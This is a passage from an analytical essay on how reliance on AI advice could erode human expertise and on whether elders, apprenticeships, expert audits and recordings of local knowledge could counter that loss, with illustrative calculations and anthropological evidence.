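Researchers have to take the tool away to detect a loss of skill, as Kosmyna and colleagues did in a study of essay writing. Participants who wrote with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided, and most could not quote from their own essays. When they later wrote without the model, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi regard this as weak evidence because the study was small and short, and because neuroscientists dispute what the brain measurements mean. Essay writing in a laboratory is also a poor guide to whether an experienced doctor or engineer would lose a skill practised for decades.

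Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which experts, including radiologists, often misinterpreted AI recommendations. This is a separate problem from losing expertise, because misinterpreting a recommendation can make a decision worse without making the expert any less skilled.

### Who will train the next experts?

A field can also lose expertise because its newcomers learn from weaker teachers, even if as many people enter it as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) analyses what happens when machines take over beginners' work. Its model concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people cannot fully put into words and therefore learn by working beside someone who has it. In the model, a novice works for one expert and later becomes as skilled as that expert. Novices compete for places with the best experts, but they have no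 savings and cannot borrow against their future skill, so they can pay for their training only by working for low wages or none.

Suppose ten leading builders each employ ten novices, and machines then take over half of the novices' tasks, so each builder needs only five. The other fifty novices find work with ten less skilled builders, who could not afford to hire before. Every novice still has a job, and twenty builders are working instead of ten, so output rises. But if the leading builders have a skill of 100 and the others 80, the average skill of the next group of experts falls from 100 to 90. Those experts then train the next novices, so the loss carries forward.

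In Ide's model, this slows growth and can leave people worse off overall, even though output rises when the machines are introduced. A count of entry-level jobs would not show the change, because the damage comes from who teaches whom. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, people learn less, but it makes no difference whom they learn from.

Automation could also help spread the best methods. If it saved the leading builders enough supervision time to run twice as many projects, each builder could again employ ten novices, and the best methods would spread as widely as before. With still more projects, these methods would spread faster. New technology that creates more work for novices has a similar benefit.

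Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of good training places better than this expansion. Several studies have found weaker employment among junior workers in occupations more exposed to AI. The studies do not track where those workers went next, and reports that some graduates now join smaller, less prestigious firms are anecdotal. In Ide's model, experts take on novices only for their labour. But Robbins's older specialists, who teach for the sake of their dependants and apprentices, might keep teaching after a machine took over the routine work.

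## Whether experienced older people can correct the loop

Many older specialists keep teaching and correcting others long after they have stopped learning for their own benefit. Robbins argues that the economic model of knowledge collapse leaves these people out, and that general knowledge could never fall to zero if the model included them. Her claim is arithmetically right, but only as long as new specialists replace those who retire.

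### The missing generation

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone has the same abilities, puts the same effort into learning, and lives for one period before new people take their place. Robbins objects that nobody in this model has decades of experience or teaches as a main occupation.

In the model, however, each new group of people inherits the whole stock of general knowledge, as though their predecessors had left complete notes. Elders therefore add to the stock only if they know something that was never recorded or keep making new observations.

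Robbins also claims that AI advice does not remove elders' reason for contributing. In the model, people learn to handle their own cases, and they learn less when a machine handles those cases for them. A retired doctor who reviews a trainee's diagnoses has no case of her own to solve. Robbins says such people work for their dependants and apprentices, and for their professional reputation.

Research in several communities supports the idea that older people have a separate motive for teaching. Torres Strait Islanders in *Following in Elders' Footsteps* said that teaching the young gave them pleasure and a sense of purpose. In *From cultural realization to psychological resilience*, a study of folk singing among ethnic minorities in China, a 74-year-old singer said he taught so that the song would not end with him. *Elderhood and Healthy Aging from an Indigenous Perspective* reviewed 20 studies,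 15 of which defined elders as older people dedicated to passing on wisdom. That definition leaves out older people who don't teach, so the review cannot show how common the motive is. None of this research examined what happens when the young can ask a machine instead.

Some of the motives Robbins lists may also be less secure than others. A specialist's reputation depends on people asking for advice, and pay can depend on people wanting to learn. In Ide's model of apprenticeship, skilled experts earn more partly because novices accept lower wages to learn from them. Novices who no longer valued that training would presumably stop accepting lower wages.

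Older people who are willing to teach also need younger people to learn from them. *One size (doesn't) fit all* describes Baniwa women in the north-west Amazon whose mothers and grandmothers had sung them lullabies. Many of the grandmothers still knew the songs, but the mothers had stopped singing them and found it easier to play their babies the radio or a recording on a phone. The women thought this was one reason the youngest children spoke Portuguese instead of Baniwa.

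Robbins concludes that even a small share of elders would keep general knowledge above zero. A steady contribution from elders has the same effect in the equations as the inflow of synthetic data that Acemoglu and colleagues considered. Relying on elders would also avoid the need to make AI advice deliberately worse, which Robbins compares to spoiling the food supply to force children to forage.

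### The grandmother hypothesis

Robbins takes the idea from evolutionary anthropology. Women commonly live for decades after menopause, which is rare among mammals and hard to explain, since natural selection favours traits that increase the number of descendants. According to the grandmother hypothesis, older women left more descendants by helping to feed their grandchildren. Hawkes (2003), in *Grandmothers and the Evolution of Human Longevity*, uses this hypothesis to link humans' long life, late maturity, menopause in midlife and early weaning.

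*Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (Hawkes, 2023) describes how longer human lifespans could have begun to evolve. As rainfall in Africa became more seasonal, plants that store water and starch in underground tubers spread. Adults could dig up the tubers, but small children were not strong enough. If a grandmother fed a weaned child, the mother could have her next baby sooner. Women who aged more slowly could help for longer, so they left more descendants, and lifespans gradually increased.

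The idea came from observations of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Hadza mothers usually gathered enough food for their children, but when they had a newborn, grandmothers supported the older children. The first sample was small. In a later simulation that started with chimpanzee-like lifespans, grandmothers' help led to a population in which about a third of adult women were past childbearing, as among hunter-gatherers today. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it happened. Hawkes acknowledged in 2003 that there was little data comparing humans with chimpanzees.

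Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Grandmothers and Children's Schooling in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that a maternal grandmother seemed to double a child's chances of survival in rural Gambia. Researchers found no benefit among the Kipsigis in Kenya. Dogon girls grew faster when their maternal grandmother was absent, probably because grandmothers who were present gave them hard work. *Living with own or husband's mother in the household* found that, across cultures, women who lived with their mother or mother-in-law had fewer children, although other differences between households could explain this.

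In *Demography of grandmothering*, Page, Dyble and colleagues (2025) observed 78 young children among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. Infants received 3% of their care from their mother's mother and 0.3% from their father's mother. Only 55% of the children had a living maternal grandmother, and 32% lived in the same camp as her. Women had dependent children of their own until about 52, and their health declined from about 59, which left them roughly seven years to help. Grandmothers who helped often did demanding work such as feeding and washing. The study measured childcare, not how much food grandmothers gathered, so it does not directly test Hawkes's proposed mechanism.

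*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* calls the Hadza food production figures implausibly high and reports that grandmothers among the Aché and Hiwi of South America produced little surplus food compared with men. It allows that grandmothers may have been more important earlier in human evolution. According to *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, a simulation study, the reason for women's long life after menopause "remains hotly debated".

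Even if Hawkes's hypothesis is right, the grandmothers in it supply food rather than knowledge. She writes that among hunter-gatherers, size and strength explain the gap between adults' and children's foraging better than teaching or long practice does. Hawkes and O'Connell (1998) had already noted in *Grandmothering, menopause, and the evolution of human life histories* that the hypothesis affects ideas about the importance of extended learning. *Grandmothering and cognitive resources are required for the emergence of menopause* is closer to Robbins's version, because menopause emerged in its simulations only when both factors were present, though cognitive resources are not the same as teaching.

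Robbins's argument depends on there being people, of either sex, who know a field well today and will keep adding to what others know, even when a machine has made learning less rewarding. It does not require any particular account of how menopause evolved.

### How much knowledge elders could preserve

Neither Robbins nor Acemoglu and colleagues put a figure on the elders' contribution, so the following calculation is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose elders add a fixed amount *g* to the stock of general knowledge in each period, and nobody else learns anything. The stock *X* then stays constant when

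1/*X* = 1/(*X* + *g*) + Σ²,

where Σ² again measures how much the world changes between periods. Solving for *X* gives

*X* = (−*g* + √(*g*² + 4*g*/Σ²)) / 2.

The stock cannot exceed 1 when Σ² is 1, however much people learn. A *g* of 0.1 keeps the stock at 0.27, and a *g* of 0.01 keeps it at 0.10. The stock falls much less than the contribution because it is roughly proportional to the square root of *g* when *g* is small. This supports Robbins's claim that a few elders can make a difference.

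But a stock above zero can still be low. In the earlier example of a community that relies on AI advice, Σ² was 0.1, which makes all these quantities ten times larger. If elders contributed 1 per period, about a fifth of what the whole community contributed before it had AI, the stock would settle at 2.7 and people would be right about the general fact 90% of the time, compared with 97% before. If elders contributed only 0.1, people would be right 67% of the time.

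In the basic model by Acemoglu and colleagues, halving someone's effort halves the general knowledge they produce. Another extension makes this output proportional to effort to the power β. If β is 0.5, a hundredfold fall in effort reduces the output only tenfold. Zero general knowledge then becomes a trap only if a 1% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than 8%, compared with 4% in the basic model. An expert who can learn something about the whole field from one odd case may have a low β.

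### Elders who never learned

The calculation with a constant *g* assumes there will always be elders who know something. Today's elders learned their trade when they were young and had no AI to ask. If the young stop learning, they will have little to teach when they are old.

To include this, suppose that what elders contribute is proportional to the effort they made one period earlier, when they were young:

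*g*(*t*) = *k* × *e*(*t* − 1).

If effort stays at zero, *g* is also zero, and nothing stops the stock from falling to zero. Zero is again a resting point, and it is a trap under the same condition as before (α below 1.25), because the elders' contribution shrinks along with that of the young.

When effort is constant, the young add λ*Ie* and the elders add *ke*, so the total is (λ*I* + *k*)*e*. Elders then have the same effect as a larger community, and if they contribute as much as the young do, the effect is the same as doubling the community's size. For a very large community with α at 1.2, doubling would raise the precision of advice it could tolerate before its knowledge collapsed by only about 0.3 units.

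The table shows the chance of being right about the general fact in the community where Σ² is 0.1 if the young stop learning altogether. Elders contribute 1 in the first period. In the last row, they retire without successors, so their contribution falls by 0.2 each period until it reaches zero.

| Elders | Start | After 5 periods | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 77% | 64% | 50% |
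| Successors replace them | 97% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nobody replaces them | 97% | 85% | 69% | 52% |

If no one succeeds them, experienced older people delay the decline by about two periods, after which it continues as it would have without them. Robbins's correction lasts only if something other than the usefulness of the answers keeps enough young people learning.

### Knowledge outside the training text

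Elders can correct a model only where they know something it doesn't. Dennison's *Holes in the web* (Aeon, 2025) describes such knowledge in India. Dharan Ashok, an architect, is trying to recover methods of making building materials from the natural polymers in local plants. Most of this knowledge was never written down, and a few elders pass it on by word of mouth in local languages. Ashok had hoped to learn how to make a certain limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew the method died before teaching him.

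No detector or filter could have preserved knowledge of the brick, because no page about it existed. Such gaps are more likely when knowledge is held in a language with little text online. Tamil has more than 86 million speakers but accounts for only 0.04% of Common Crawl. Dennison also cites a study of 12,495 uses of medicinal plants in three regions of the world, which found that over 75% were known in only one local language.

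Elders may also remember what goes wrong when people abandon a practice. The Neeruganti community managed the linked lakes of Bengaluru for centuries. Its members removed silt, planted vegetation to limit erosion, and advised farmers which crops suited the year's rain. Dams, boreholes and centralised management then displaced them, and the city built over some of the lakes and canals. Bengaluru now suffers floods and water shortages, which Dennison attributes partly to poor planning and unchecked growth. People who restore the lakes often consult Neeruganti elders, whose knowledge is mostly absent from digital sources.

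Some skills are hard to put in writing. A 19-year-old singer in the Chinese study recalled that her teacher never told her the words were wrong. Instead, the teacher sang the line softly, and the singer remembered how to shape her mouth. A transcript of that lesson would include the words of the song but not the correction.

Experience also helps people recognise an answer that sounds right but isn't. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* suggests dividing knowledge into facts, skills, understanding of causes, and the ability to frame problems and judge answers. AI replaces facts and routine skills most easily and judgement least easily. A builder who has seen damp destroy a wall may question advice to repair it with cement, even if the advice is well written and matches most pages on the subject. The division is plausible, but Kallel and El Louadi do not measure how well experienced people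 catch a model's mistakes.

### Old beliefs and small numbers

An elder's knowledge may be out of date. In the community where Σ² is 0.1, even a perfect observation made ten periods ago would now be right only 68% of the time. How quickly knowledge goes out of date depends on the field. The properties of lime change little over a builder's lifetime, but a doctor's knowledge of drugs may need revision within a few years. Elders have to keep observing to keep contributing as the model defines it.

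Some traditional beliefs were never reliable. Dennison's father had a tumour on his tongue that showed signs of malignancy. His doctors recommended surgery, but he secretly took a herbal preparation instead, and over several months the tumour disappeared. Dennison still doesn't know whether the herbs worked. One recovery, with no similar patients for comparison, cannot show whether they did, and a model trained on the story could make a dangerous recommendation.

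Experienced people also disagree. Dennison's sister, a trained doctor, wanted the surgery, while his parents trusted traditional medicine. A developer who hired elders to correct a model would have to decide whose experience counted. Kallel and El Louadi warn that any list of knowledge worth protecting favours some groups' expertise over others'. The developer could record the disagreement and the evidence on each side, which would at least keep the minority view in the text.

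A technique can also be lost because too few people know it. Suppose each elder who knows it has a 10% chance each year of dying or becoming unable to teach. If only one elder knows it, the chance that nobody can teach it after ten years is 65%. With three elders the chance is 28%, and with ten it is about 1%. Rare facts in a body of text can be lost in the same way, because they appear only a few times.

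Shortages of this kind already occur in computing. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) points to old software that critical systems still depend on but few people know how to maintain. It argues that companies could repeat the problem on a larger scale if they use AI to replace junior staff. The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no measurements of lost expertise.

### Senior experts as auditors

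Robbins proposes that senior practitioners in fields such as medicine, law, engineering and education audit the output of AI models over long periods. They would have the authority to turn the failures they found into new standards, documentation and training material. One correction could then improve the advice everybody receives, unlike having a doctor approve each answer.

Robbins says this role does not yet exist. At present, she says, young gig workers rate answers by a set of rules, and the people who build and evaluate the models are overwhelmingly young. She gives no figures for their ages. Nobody seems to have published measurements of what a long-term audit by senior practitioners achieves.

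An audit would work best if the experts chose their own questions. If one answer in 1,000 contains a particular serious error, an auditor who spends five minutes checking each randomly selected answer needs about 250 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A nurse who has seen elderly patients become dizzy on a drug can ask the model about that and find the omission in a few minutes.

The auditors' mistakes would spread in the same way as their corrections, since repeated selection moves a model towards whatever they accept. A panel whose members trained under the same teachers could remove a correct new finding because it contradicted what they had all been taught. Auditors would therefore need current evidence, such as patient records or test results, and others would need a way to challenge their decisions.

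### Expert-written text and tests

Experts could also write training material themselves, and a rare subject might need only a little. How long a fact lasts under resampling depends on how many copies of it exist, so nine more accounts of the dizziness, each describing what a different nurse saw, could make a large difference even among trillions of words. If one nurse wrote all ten accounts from a single case, the fact would survive just as well, but readers and models could treat that case as ten separate ones.

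Existing experiments offer only indirect evidence that experienced older people can correct the loop. Professionally written summaries helped Feng and colleagues select better training text, and fresh human writing preserved rare words in Le's chains. Neither experiment compared experienced specialists with other writers, so they cannot show how much experience itself helps.

Experts may be especially useful for writing tests of the rare knowledge that standard exams leave out. Experienced nurses, builders or lawyers could list unusual cases that beginners get wrong. Developers could then put the same questions to successive models to detect any loss of this knowledge, although the tests would not restore it. The questions would have to stay out of the training text, or a model could pass by memorising the answers.

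### Recording what people know

Perumal Vivekanandan, who founded the Indian organisation SEVA in 1992, has documented more than 8,600 local practices in farming, animal husbandry and conservation by travelling from village to village. This preserves knowledge that might otherwise die with the people who hold it, but many of the practices remain scientifically untested. Funders question their legitimacy, and universities see little incentive to examine them. Some have suggested that SEVA pay for the tests itself, but it would need funders to do so.

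The same problem keeps local knowledge out of AI systems that could use it. Dennison spoke to a senior leader behind a farming chatbot that serves more than 8 million people in four countries. Its advice comes mostly from government and international databases, which rely on research literature, so it leaves out local practices that may work. The organisation can defend relying on these sources if something goes wrong. Adding all 8,600 practices untested would expose farmers to the ones that fail, so the practices need testing, however many are collected.

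In the model, a recording adds to the stock of knowledge once, whereas elders contribute *g* every period. If nobody else is learning and Σ² is 0.1, adding 1 to a stock of 5 delays the decline by a third of a period, while adding 1 to a stock of 1 delays it by five periods. A recording therefore helps most when little other knowledge remains, provided that it still describes the world correctly.

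Recordings can also help people resume teaching. The Baniwa women planned to use their phones to record lullabies from grandmothers and aunts in the villages upriver, practise the songs together, and sing to their own children again. The children would then hear the songs from someone who could correct their words. *One size (doesn't) fit all* does not report whether the children learned more Baniwa.

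### Protecting apprenticeships

Audits, tests and recordings all depend on experts, so none of them solves the problem of older experts having no successors. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* argues that each generation of experts exists because the previous one was willing to work more slowly for a while to train it. A company that competes on speed has little reason to do this, especially if its trainees may leave for a competitor.

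Professional rules can require training, as medicine does with its minimum years. Robbins objects that Acemoglu and colleagues treat such rules only as a limit on how identical people behave, not as a way of producing a different kind of person. Both effects would help. Suppose compulsory training keeps the young contributing 0.5 per period in the community where Σ² is 0.1. People would then be right about the general fact 84% of the time, the same as with an equal inflow of synthetic data. If those trainees later contributed another 0.5 as elders, the figure would rise to 90% and stay there, because each set of trainees would replace the last.

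The benefit depends on what trainees do during those years. Trainees who copy a model's answer to every question can complete the required time without learning enough to correct anyone. A training programme could reserve some cases for unaided work and have a senior colleague review both the reasoning and the result. Researchers could test whether this preserves expertise by randomly assigning trainees to programmes with or without such protected work, then testing them several years later on unusual cases without AI. No such trial seems to have reported results yet.
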